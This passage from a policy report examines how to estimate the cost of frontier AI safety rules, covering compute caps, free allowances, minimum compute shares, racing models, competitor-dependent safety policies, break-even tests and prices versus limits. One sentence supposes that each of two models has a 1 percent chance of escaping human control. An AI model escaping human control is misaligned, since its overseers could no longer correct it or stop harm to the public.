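where the left side is again the value of another hour after rent, and p is the allowance price. Suppose each hour used this year brings half a free allowance next year, developers expect the price to stay the same, and they want a 10 percent return (all invented). Then p = 1 + 0.5p/1.1, which gives a price of $1.83. A and B still use 500 million and 300 million hours, and the cap still costs $100 million, because both get the same bonus. But an analyst who read the price as the marginal cost would overstate it by 83 percent.

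The total cost rises if the bonus differs between developers. Suppose the regulator fixes A's future allowances but lets B's grow with use, perhaps because B is a new company, and each hour B uses earns it future allowances worth $0.40. The allowance price becomes $1.20, A uses 480 million hours, B uses 320 million, and the cap costs $104 million. Free trading does not remove the extra cost, because B's private benefit from an hour is now larger than the value of the work done in that hour.

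The same incentive can appear before the cap starts. If developers know that this year's use will determine their allowances, they have reason to run work that isn't worth its rent. Choosing a base year that is already over removes that incentive.

### Evidence from the EU carbon market

Zaklan (2023), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, tested whether European power producers' emissions were independent of how allowances were allocated. From 2013, most producers had to buy allowances that they had previously received free, but ten countries could keep giving some away. Zaklan compared emissions in the two groups before and after the change. Overall, and for large emitters, he found no sign that losing free allowances changed emissions. Companies bought more allowances instead. He found weaker evidence that small emitters did react, which he attributes to trading costs or behavioural bias.

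*Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)* (Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Zaklan's main results using the study's data and code, then varied the method. The finding for the whole sector and for large emitters generally held up, but the effect on small emitters did not in most versions. A different definition of which companies had lost their free allowances reversed the sign of most estimates, so the size and direction of any small effect remain uncertain.

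This is fairly good evidence that independence can hold approximately in a large, established market. It is weaker evidence for a new market with a few AI developers, where one large buyer could easily move the price.

### Bornstein and Bedi's efficiency benchmark

Bornstein and Bedi's 2026 proposal for AI allocates free allowances by a benchmark:

allowances = O × B × C

O is a company's output, which they measure in computing operations. B is the power an efficient company needs per operation, and C is an assistance factor that the regulator sets for each company. A company that needs E units of power per operation can then run

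O × C × B/E

operations without buying more allowances. Suppose O is 100 units, B is 1 kilowatt per unit and C is 1 (invented figures), so a company gets 100 kilowatts. If it needs 0.8 kilowatts per unit, it can run 125 units, or run 100 and sell 20 kilowatts. If it needs 1.25 kilowatts per unit, it has to buy 25 kilowatts to keep running 100 units.

The scheme is meant to save energy and help smaller companies, not to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The allowances would be free so that companies don't move abroad to avoid paying for them, and efficient start-ups could sell their surplus. Because the cap leaves out training, a developer could use the freed accelerators to train more capable models.

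Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company facing an allowance price uses less compute than it would without one. If its error rate falls with compute to the power n (n was 1 in the earlier example, where use fell from 10 units to 7.1), its use falls from

(n/r)^(1/(n+1)) to (n/(r + p))^(1/(n+1))

If p equals r, as in that example, and n is 0.05, the company uses only 52 percent as much compute. Neither formula includes the number of free allowances, as independence predicts. In their own model, then, a large company given an equal share would buy allowances and serve just as many users as it would with a larger share, although it would be poorer. This undercuts their argument against equal shares, which is that a large company would have to serve fewer users.

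Their numerical experiments plot these formulas for a range of compute costs, with the allowance price either fixed or rising with the square root of the compute cost. Compute use falls in every case, and a company with enough free allowances is better off than it would be without the scheme. The plots illustrate the theorem but can't show how real companies would behave.

The model also covers only one year, so it leaves out the effect of current output on future allowances. Bornstein and Bedi suggest measuring output in operations and cite the EU's two-year rolling average as a precedent. Under that rule, a company that ran more operations now would get more allowances later. If those future allowances were worth half the current price, the company in the earlier example would use 8.2 units of compute instead of 7.1.

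Their formula doesn't support their expectation that total operations will fall along with the benchmark as companies become more efficient. If B and E both halve, the company receives half as much power but can run just as many operations. If O grows with the industry, the company can run more. The scheme might well save power per operation, but a regulator that wanted to limit the total would have to scale all the allocations down to a fixed sum.

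### The AI Futures Project's minimum shares

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed almost the opposite restriction, a minimum share of compute for serving customers. In its example, each frontier developer would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check these percentages.

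The minimum shares would drastically change how Anthropic uses compute. Judging by its accounts for the first half of 2026, serving paying and free users took at most 34 percent of its compute spending, and safety research took perhaps 4 percent. If total compute spending stayed at $8.95 billion, the minimum shares would raise spending on serving users from about $3.0 billion to $6.3 billion and spending on safety research from about $0.4 billion to $2.2 billion. Spending on everything else, including training and internal use, would fall from about $5.6 billion to $0.4 billion. The extra service would bring in revenue, but probably less per dollar of compute than existing service does.

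A minimum safety share would encourage companies to relabel capability research as safety research, so the AI Futures Project would have auditors check whether the work is public instead of whether it is really about safety. A company that used this share of its compute for capability research would pay the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefits.

By default, companies would publish all results and code from these workloads, with pre-approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would make sure that any progress on capabilities was published. The minimum would start at perhaps 5 percent, so that companies would do little harm even if they used all of it for capability research. The government would raise it towards 25 percent once the rules seemed to work. Companies could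 also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

Publication probably deters relabelling less than this argument suggests, because the company must spend the compute on published work either way. It is choosing between published capability research and published safety research. If the capability research is worth $4 million to the company even after rivals copy it, and the safety research is worth $1 million (invented figures), the company still prefers the capability research. It would choose safety research only if helping its rivals hurt it enough to make the capability research worth less. The AI Futures Project allows for some of this leakage in its projections, where the safety compute advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute spent directly on capability research would.

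A company that publishes its safety research may keep its best code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it, which makes the results less relevant to its most advanced models. To use invented figures, if an accelerator-hour costs $4 and published research is 60 percent as useful as research that uses the best code, an hour's worth of fully useful research costs $6.67, a difference that an auditor who counted only hours would miss.

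The cost of lost secrecy is harder to estimate. If a company loses $200 million of its advantage by publishing and its rivals gain $150 million (invented figures), the industry's net loss is $50 million. The industry could even gain overall if rivals no longer have to repeat the research. The calculation changes if rivals use the findings to build more dangerous models.

The forum post *Total research transparency would be nice* considers the more extreme option of publishing all AI research. It warns that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the US would give up much of its lead over China. The post expects a more limited system built on outside auditors. If the US acts alone, the AI Futures Project also prefers publishing only safety research.

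The project ranks constant shares below a well-run system that limits each company's risk directly. Constant shares gain most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak, but in the project's view time matters more later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. They also give a developer no particular reason to withdraw a model that misbehaves. But they apply equally to every company, so a hostile government would find it harder to use them against one developer.

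### Why minimum shares produce no market price

A minimum share applies inside each company, so a developer that exceeds it cannot sell the excess. Suppose A has 1,200 million accelerator-hours and B has 800 million, and each would use half for capability research. A rule that limits research to 40 percent cuts A's research from 600 million hours to 480 million and B's from 400 million to 320 million. If research has the marginal values used above, this matches the proportional cut. It costs $104 million, and another hour of research is worth $1.20 above rent to A and $0.80 above rent to B. The regulator cannot infer either value from seeing both companies at exactly 40 percent.

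The share rule also does not limit total research compute. If A doubled its accelerators, it could use 960 million hours for research, more than it originally wanted. A developer can therefore get more research compute by expanding its other uses of compute.

That gives each company an internal price for research. Under the AI Futures Project's percentages, one more hour of research requires 14 more hours for customers and 5 more for safety. If i and s are the values of one more hour in those two uses, the developer's cost of another research hour is

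r + 14(r − i) + 5(r − s)

If rent is $3, a marginal customer hour is worth $2.80 and a safety hour is worth $1 to the developer (all invented figures), another research hour costs $15.80. This assumes the developer can rent as many accelerators as it wants. If it can't, the cost is the value of the displaced work. Either way, the inputs are the developer's own estimates, which no outside buyer or seller tests.

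A regulator could create a price by letting companies trade their limits. If B could sell A the right to 20 million hours of research, A would use 500 million and B 300 million. The right would sell for about $1 an hour, and the total cost would fall from $104 million to $100 million. But the regulator would first have to turn each company's percentage into a fixed number of hours for the year, which would make the rule a cap.

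## How does the cost depend on what rivals do?

In the examples so far, every rule restricted A and B alike. A safety measure usually costs a developer more if its rivals don't adopt it too, because its customers can switch to them.

### Acting alone and acting together

Suppose developers A and B are each considering a safeguard that costs $20 million a year in staff and compute and makes their models slower. If only A adopts it, customers who bring A $100 million a year in profit move to B, which earns $90 million from them. If both adopt it, few customers have a reason to switch, and each loses $5 million from customers who buy less. These figures are invented.

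| Who adopts the safeguard | Change in A's profit | Change in B's profit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only A | −$120m | +$90m | −$30m |
| Only B | +$90m | −$120m | −$30m |
| Both | −$25m | −$25m | −$50m |

If A adopts the safeguard alone, it loses $120 million, but $90 million of that is a transfer to B. The two developers together lose $30 million, and a full account would add any loss to customers. If both adopt the safeguard, they lose $50 million in total. An analyst who asked each developer what it would lose by acting alone, and added the answers, would report $240 million, nearly five times what they would lose if both adopted it.

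The developers may fail to adopt the safeguard even if both would benefit. Suppose each safeguard in use saves each developer $40 million a year in expected harm, for instance from a disaster that would discredit the whole industry. If both adopt the safeguard, each is $55 million a year better off than if neither does. But A's own safeguard saves A only $40 million, and it lowers A's profit by $120 million if B hasn't adopted one or $115 million if B has. Each developer is therefore better off without the safeguard, whatever the other does.

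Many rules cover only some of a developer's rivals. If A's cost falls in proportion to q, the share of its rivals' sales that the rule covers, it is

120 − 95q

in millions of dollars. Covering 80 percent of rivals' sales would reduce A's cost to $44 million. That is too low if the uncovered companies are the ones customers would most readily switch to.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* suggests that a delay could drive customers to companies that release freely downloadable models. It cites Epoch AI's estimate that these models trail closed ones by only about four months. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. So even if all the leading closed-model companies delayed their releases together, they could lose customers to open models if the delay were long.

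### The Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model

Jensen and colleagues model a race in which each developer buys compute at price r and divides it between safety, X_s, and performance, X_p:

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

As before, p is performance, s is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Developer 1's chance of winning is its share of total performance:

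q₁ = p₁ ÷ (p₁ + p₂)

In the main version, either developer can cause a disaster, so the probability that neither does is

σ = [s₁ ÷ (1 + s₁)] × [s₂ ÷ (1 + s₂)]

The winner receives a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. A disaster costs each developer d. Developer 1 chooses X_s and X_p to maximise its expected payoff:

u₁ = σq₁ − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

Dearer compute makes developers buy less for both purposes, and less performance compute makes safety easier to achieve. Putting the first equation into the second shows which effect is stronger. If a developer multiplies both X_s and X_p by c, its odds of safety change by a factor of

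c^(α − θβ)

Buying less of both therefore raises safety if θβ is greater than α. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition holds when identical developers also adjust how they divide their compute: a higher price raises safety if and only if θ > α/β. (The introduction to the February 2023 paper states the condition the wrong way round, but the equations support this version.)

The next table shows the solutions to the equations for two identical developers. The constants are invented, with α and β set to one half, A to 10, and B and d to 1. The price of a unit of compute is expressed as a fraction of the prize.

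| θ | Chance of disaster at a compute price of 0.1 | Chance of disaster at a compute price of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.6% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 1.5 | 13.5% | 12.7% |

Only the change within a row is meaningful, because the level depends on the unit used for performance.

In the same calculation, a developer's cost depends on whether its rival also pays the higher price. With θ at 1, doubling the price of compute for both developers costs them nothing, because each buys half as much for the same money and still has an even chance of winning. If only one developer pays the doubled price, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 42 percent. Its expected value falls by 6 percent of the prize, and its rival's rises by 7 percent of the prize.

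The joint cost is zero here partly because the model holds the prize constant. In reality, customers would also lose something if both developers built weaker AI systems.

### Unequal developers

When developers differ, cheaper compute for one also changes how much risk the other takes. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the regulator wants, because the rival can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. Jensen's *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, explains that safety can be especially low when one developer is slightly ahead, because the other may cut corners to catch up.

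Jensen and colleagues also compare a leader with a laggard that gets half as much performance from the same compute. In one illustration, a subsidy halves the recipient's price of compute. If safety becomes moderately harder as performance rises, subsidising only the leader works best because it relieves the pressure to race. If safety becomes much harder, giving no subsidy is better than subsidising the leader. If θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the laggard is better than helping the leader. If only the winner can cause one, helping the leader is better whenever θ is above −1.

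The model supports subsidising the more cautious developer only in some cases. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, the subsidy should go to the developer that thinks safety is hard. When their beliefs differ less, subsidising the less cautious developer can be safer, because giving the cautious one an advantage can push its rival to take more risks, whereas the cautious developer is less willing to cut safety when it falls behind.

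These results come from a numerical solver rather than a mathematical proof. Jensen and colleagues tested each claim at many combinations of constants and call the claims "robust observations about the model's behavior", but exceptions could exist between the combinations they tested. The solver repeatedly calculates each developer's best response to the other until the answers stop changing, which usually works but isn't guaranteed to.

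The model also leaves out staff and assumes that developers choose only once, know everything about each other and cannot leave the race. The most important gap for a cost estimate is that nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Without that measurement, an analyst can't tell whether more expensive compute would make developers more or less safe.

### Why racing inflates bids for compute

In a race, part of what a developer pays for compute buys a better chance of beating its rivals. In the model, when two developers are equal and β is one half, using 1 percent more compute for performance raises the chance of winning by

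½ × ½ × β × 1% = 0.125 percentage points

before counting any effect on the risk of disaster. If the prize is $10 billion and the developer uses 500 million accelerator-hours, it gains $12.5 million from 5 million more hours, or $2.50 per hour. Its rival loses the same amount.

Suppose the same hour also produces services worth $1.50 more than its rent (these figures are invented). The developer would then bid up to $4 for an allowance to use it, although society would lose only $1.50 if nobody used the hour. If its rival bids the same way, the allowance price is $2.50 per hour higher than the social cost of tightening a cap.

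An analyst could try to separate the two parts by asking what a developer would pay for more compute if its rivals received the same increase. The answer would exclude most of the value of getting ahead, but it could still understate the value to society, because customers often gain more from a model than they pay for it.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a more extreme case, in which developers race even though they expect to lose money on balance. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Deploying a very powerful system costs $10 billion. It has an 80 percent chance of earning $100 billion and a 20 percent chance of a disaster that costs each developer $500 billion. In billions of dollars, the expected payoffs are

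deploy first: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30

let the rival deploy first: −0.2 × 500 = −100

The disaster lowers both payoffs by the same $100 billion, so its size doesn't affect the choice. The developer would pay up to $70 billion more to go first, although deployment leaves the two developers $130 billion worse off in total than if neither deployed.

This argument assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and that a disaster is equally likely whoever goes first. If a developer can reduce the risk, as it can in the model by Jensen and colleagues, the size of the disaster matters again. Tan also discusses earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who studied the stage before a race begins. They found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of going first.

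Some evidence suggests that developers buy compute partly to stay ahead of rivals. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers to maintain its technological edge. According to thezvi, the company claims in its filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. Neither source shows how much of the spending goes toward staying ahead and how much toward services that customers want.

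### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Several developers reserve the right to do less on safety if their rivals do less. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research nonprofit GovAI, examined the safety policies that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six organisations explicitly or implicitly compared their own risk with that of competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

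OpenAI's policy allowed it to weaken its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

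The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves little if criminals can use a rival's model instead. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if criminals know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and get no extra help from using the two models together. Accidents such as harmful health advice are different, because they increase with the number of people who use poorly protected models. And if each of two models has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, releasing both roughly doubles the risk.

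A developer would also have to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from outside, which is hard when companies keep some safeguards secret. Small concessions can compound. If six developers in turn each accepted a change that raised total risk by a hypothetical 5 percent, total risk would rise by 34 percent.

These clauses make the baseline for a cost estimate depend on what rivals do. A rule that stops one developer from weakening its safeguards may also keep five others from weakening theirs. An analyst who looked only at the first developer would miss the costs and benefits for the other five.

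Anthropic has gradually widened the exceptions in its own safety policy. Its 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. The newsletter Memorandum says the new policy requires a pause only if Anthropic is leading the frontier and the risk of catastrophe is material. It says the company argues that stopping alone would only change who led the race.

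In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should keep the option to slow or pause frontier development. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same.

Anthropic's stock-market filing is consistent with this. The company warns investors that its models may improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept fewer limits, Yeni Şafak reports. It also warns that other companies may not adopt similar measures, and that its own measures may not fully mitigate the resulting risks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators even if rivals don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

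This shows that Anthropic thinks slowing down alone would be expensive, but not how expensive. A company also has reason to mention every plausible risk in a filing.

### What a developer can gain by acting alone

A safety measure can also bring a developer business. Williams and colleagues suggest that being known for safety may attract customers, partners and skilled staff, prepare a company for future rules, and protect its reputation after an incident. They do not measure any of these gains.

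In the payoff example, suppose A's safeguard attracts cautious business customers who bring in $30 million of profit, and lowers A's expected legal payouts by $15 million (again invented figures). The cost of acting alone falls from $120 million to $75 million. If the new customers come from B, their $30 million is another transfer, and A may lose it once B adopts the safeguard too. A would still save on payouts. An analyst who counts both the avoided harm to victims and the lower payouts as benefits would count the same harm twice, because the payouts compensate victims for it.

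The evidence on sales is weak. Yeni Şafak reports that open models processed more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August 2026, while Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending there. Customers pay extra for Anthropic's models, but perhaps for better answers rather than for safety. Jensen and colleagues think the safety tax could disappear in markets where only safe products sell, such as the market for self-driving cars.

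The case for lower liability is somewhat stronger. Williams and colleagues note that a company that introduces a safeguard and later weakens it can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Copying a careless rival may not be a defence either. They give the analogy of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to make him ill. No single mine could have prevented the illness by taking precautions, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold each of them liable. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic concedes in the filing that its insurance may be inadequate, so avoiding lawsuits may be especially valuable to it.

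A careful developer can still suffer from a rival's mistake. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. One developer's safeguards therefore protect its rivals too, but it cannot charge them for the benefit.

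Anthropic's choices give a rough idea of how these gains compare with the costs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. It can therefore accept some losses for safety, and it has already delayed training one powerful model over security concerns. But while it is willing to admit outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, it won't commit to a general slowdown unless they do too. This suggests that it expects slowing down alone to cost far more than it would gain in trust or lower liability.

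## How should cost estimates affect policy design?

A government can make all the leading developers adopt a measure together, which usually costs each of them less than adopting it alone. It still has to decide whether the added safety is worth the cost and how to write the rule, and it needs a different cost figure for each decision.

| Decision | Cost figure it needs | What to compare it with |
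|---|---|---|
| Whether to act | Total social cost | Expected harm avoided |
| How strict to be | Marginal cost of the next step | Harm avoided by that step |
| Whom to cover | Cost per developer, with fixed costs listed separately | Risk that the developer adds |
| When to start | Cost at short notice and at long notice | Protection lost by waiting |
| Which instrument to use | How fast marginal cost rises, and how uncertain it is | How fast harm rises |

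### Cost-benefit and cost-effectiveness analysis

Cost-benefit analysis values a measure's costs and benefits in money to determine whether the measure is worth having. Cost-effectiveness analysis takes a goal or a budget as given and compares how much different measures achieve for the money, so it doesn't require putting a price on a catastrophe.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a testing rule lowers the yearly probability of a catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points for $400 million, and a compute cap lowers it by 0.05 points for $2 billion. Testing costs $20 billion per point and the cap costs $40 billion, so testing is more cost-effective. Whether either is worthwhile depends on the size of the loss. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, avoiding one percentage point of risk is worth $100 billion and both measures are worthwhile. If it would cost $3 trillion, a point is worth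 $30 billion and only testing is worthwhile.

Gan compares taking safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. This is a cost-effectiveness analysis, which can rank plans under a given limit on lost services but can't determine how high that limit should be.

In February 2025, OMB rescinded the 2023 edition of Circular A-4, its instructions to US agencies for cost-benefit analysis, and reinstated the 2003 edition, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025).

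### The break-even test

An analyst who knows the cost of a measure but not its effect can calculate how large the effect would have to be:

break-even risk reduction = cost of the measure ÷ loss if the catastrophe happens

A measure that costs $1 billion is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to below 4.99 percent. The cost and the probability must cover the same period.

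US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so a loss of $10 trillion is roughly equivalent to a million deaths. If the catastrophe killed everyone in the United States, the loss would be about 340 times larger and the break-even reduction would be only 0.00003 points. Supporters of almost any measure could claim that it achieves a reduction that small, and nobody could check the claim.

The test is therefore more useful for rejecting measures than for approving them. A measure can also increase risk, for instance by moving work to a less careful rival. In an invented example, the $1 billion measure might have a 50 percent chance of lowering the probability by 0.02 points, a 20 percent chance of raising it by 0.01 points and a 30 percent chance of having no effect. The expected reduction would be 0.008 points, worth $800 million, so the measure would fail because it costs more than that.

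To decide how strict a rule should be, the analyst has to apply the test separately to each increase in strictness. Suppose a basic version costs $200 million and removes 0.009 points of risk, while the full version costs $1 billion and removes 0.011 points (again invented). The full version passes as a whole, because 0.011 points are worth $1.1 billion. But the extra $800 million buys only another 0.002 points, worth $200 million, so the government should choose the basic version.

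### How much is it worth to avoid a catastrophe?

Some people object to putting any finite value on the loss. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, a standard risk assessment would treat the severity as infinite. Any reduction in risk would then justify any expense, and the assessment could not rank two measures that both reduce it. The paper suggests the principle from British safety regulation that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This avoids putting a value on the catastrophe, but someone still has to judge which costs are reasonable.

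Lawyers and economists also disagree about how cost estimates should affect policy. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes McGinnis's argument that AI regulation aimed at existential risk would block extraordinary benefits because of exaggerated fears. It also notes that Sunstein, a prominent defender of cost-benefit analysis, does not recommend it for risks of catastrophic damage. He asks only that regulators choose the least costly way to reach their goal. The UN climate convention similarly calls for cost-effective precautions.

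Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses ordinary values of life instead. An economist at Stanford, he assumes that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period, and models how spending lowers it:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here x is spending, δ₀ the risk without any spending, φ the share of the risk that money can remove, and α the effectiveness of spending. Jones sets φ to one half and chooses α so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. He values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

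With these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, or roughly $13,000 per person per year at a GDP of about $85,000 per person. This spending would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

| Change to the assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2 percent | 23.2% |
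| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. Zero is best when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. By his approximation, the first dollar spent in the main case saves lives worth about $3. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, that dollar would save lives worth about 30 cents, and the best level of spending would be zero.

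Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that a low risk can justify a large payment. In their model, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, even at the very low end of experts' risk estimates. But they assume the payment makes AI completely safe, while Jones allows for spending that only partly works.

The weakest input in Jones's calculation is the effectiveness of safety spending, which nobody has measured. The 65 percent is a share of the simulations, so it depends on the ranges he chose. His result is a fairly strong argument that the value of avoiding a catastrophe could justify spending much more on safety than is spent today. It doesn't show that any particular rule is worth its cost, because it doesn't specify what the money would buy.

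### A price or a limit?

A regulator that wants developers to use less compute for risky work can limit the amount or put a price on it, for instance through a tax. If it knew the costs and benefits exactly, it could get the same result either way. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which is better when cost is uncertain:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) ÷ (2C″²)

Δ is the expected advantage of a price over a limit, in money. In this application:

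- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost.
- C″ is how fast marginal cost rises as developers give up more hours of compute.
- B″ is how fast the marginal benefit changes as they do so. It is negative, because the first hours given up prevent the most harm.

A price is better if Δ is positive, which happens when marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls. The formula assumes that marginal cost and marginal benefit change at a steady rate near the chosen level, that errors about cost and benefit are unrelated, and that the regulator can't quickly correct its choice. Uncertainty about the benefit doesn't affect Δ because it hurts both instruments equally.

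In the invented example of developers A and B, a cap made them give up 200 million hours, and the last hour cost them $1. Marginal cost rose by half a cent for each further million hours, so C″ is 0.005. If marginal cost is equally likely to turn out 50 cents higher or 50 cents lower than expected, σ² is 0.25. Developers give up 200 million hours under the cap in either case, but under a $1 tax they give up 100 million if costs are high and 300 million if costs are low.

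| Fall in marginal benefit per million hours given up | Δ | Better instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | +$20m | Price |
| 2 cents | −$75m | Limit |

If costs turn out high, the tax lets developers keep 100 million hours that the cap would remove, which saves them $125 million. Those hours cause $105 million of expected harm in the first row but $200 million in the second. When harm rises steeply with use, a cap is better because it keeps use at a known level.

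Steeply rising marginal cost favours a price for a similar reason. If a limit is slightly too tight, developers must give up very valuable hours, but under a tax they can pay to keep them. For a given B″, this advantage peaks when marginal cost rises twice as fast as marginal benefit falls. It then shrinks towards zero as marginal cost rises more steeply, because developers give up almost the same number of hours under either instrument.

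Whether a price or a limit is better for frontier AI depends on how risk grows with compute. A price is better if every hour of compute adds about the same risk, and a limit is better if danger jumps once a model reaches a certain capability. Weitzman's example of such a jump is a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft, where offering to pay for flights could bring too few.

Nobody has measured these slopes for frontier AI, but there is some reason to favour a limit. A research breakthrough could make compute both more valuable and more dangerous, so developers would pay the tax and keep using compute just when restraint mattered most. If the marginal benefit in the first row of the table were 30 cents higher whenever costs were high, and 30 cents lower whenever they were low, Δ would fall from +$20 million to −$10 million. Weitzman also shows that uncertainty about the slope of marginal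 cost favours a limit.

He finds that the case for a price is stronger when there are many producers with unrelated costs, because a price shifts production to whoever can do it most cheaply. This argument is weaker for frontier AI, because there are only a few developers with similar technology and a cap with trading can also shift compute between them. Trading is risky, however, if an hour of compute is more dangerous at one developer than at another. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can be better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes.

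A tax would also raise money. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for using revenue from the AI sector to fund its oversight. But if a company needs half as many operations for the same output, a tax per operation would charge it half as much, as *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) points out, even though its models may be just as dangerous as before.

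### Combining a limit with a price

Weitzman considered only a single price or a single limit because they are simple, but they are not always the best options. A regulator could also set a cap and promise to sell extra allowances at a fixed price, which puts a ceiling on the allowance price.

In the high-cost case above, the cap alone would push the allowance price to $1.50. With a ceiling of $1.20, developers give up 140 million hours instead of 200 million. This saves them $81 million but allows 60 million more hours of risky compute. The lost safety is worth $62 million if marginal benefit changes slowly (first row of the table) and $96 million if it changes quickly (second row), so the ceiling is worth having only if marginal benefit changes slowly.

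The regulator can limit the loss by selling at most 30 million extra allowances, after which the price would rise to $1.35. It can also set a price floor. If costs turned out low, the allowance price would fall to $0.50 without a floor. A floor of $0.80 would make developers give up another 60 million hours while doing so was cheap.

A ceiling on risk instead limits the danger and lets the cost vary. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) combines a cap on the monthly probability of catastrophe with a promise that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late. Whether a regulator can meet both limits depends on how productive safety research is.

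In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety knowledge, so research must halve the danger almost six times. Even with all of a developer's compute, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 of the 30 months before the deadline. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

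A developer can come close to this minimum by first putting all its compute into safety research, then following its original development path. Its compute grows in the meantime, so after a year's wait, capability research needs only one eighth of it instead of half.

This plan can meet both promises if safety research is at least 21 percent more productive than the minimum. If it is only just that productive, one version of the plan gives up 13 percent of the value of five years of customer services and leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At the productivity Gan assumes, the version with the smallest loss gives up only 4.1 percent. Better evidence about safety research could therefore greatly reduce the loss needed to meet the same promises. As in Gan's other model, these figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts.

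### Whom to cover

Fixed compliance costs burden small developers most, so a regulator should check that applying a requirement to them is worthwhile. If a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion in losses, an annual audit that costs $5 million (an invented figure) breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.00005 percentage points. An audit is more likely to achieve that reduction at a developer of the most capable models than at a company that makes a small specialised one.

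In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would use a company's spending, instead of the compute used for a model, to decide which developers to regulate. In their example, the rules would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year or plans to this year. They think this would spare start-ups and focus scarce regulatory staff on the five to ten US companies at the frontier.

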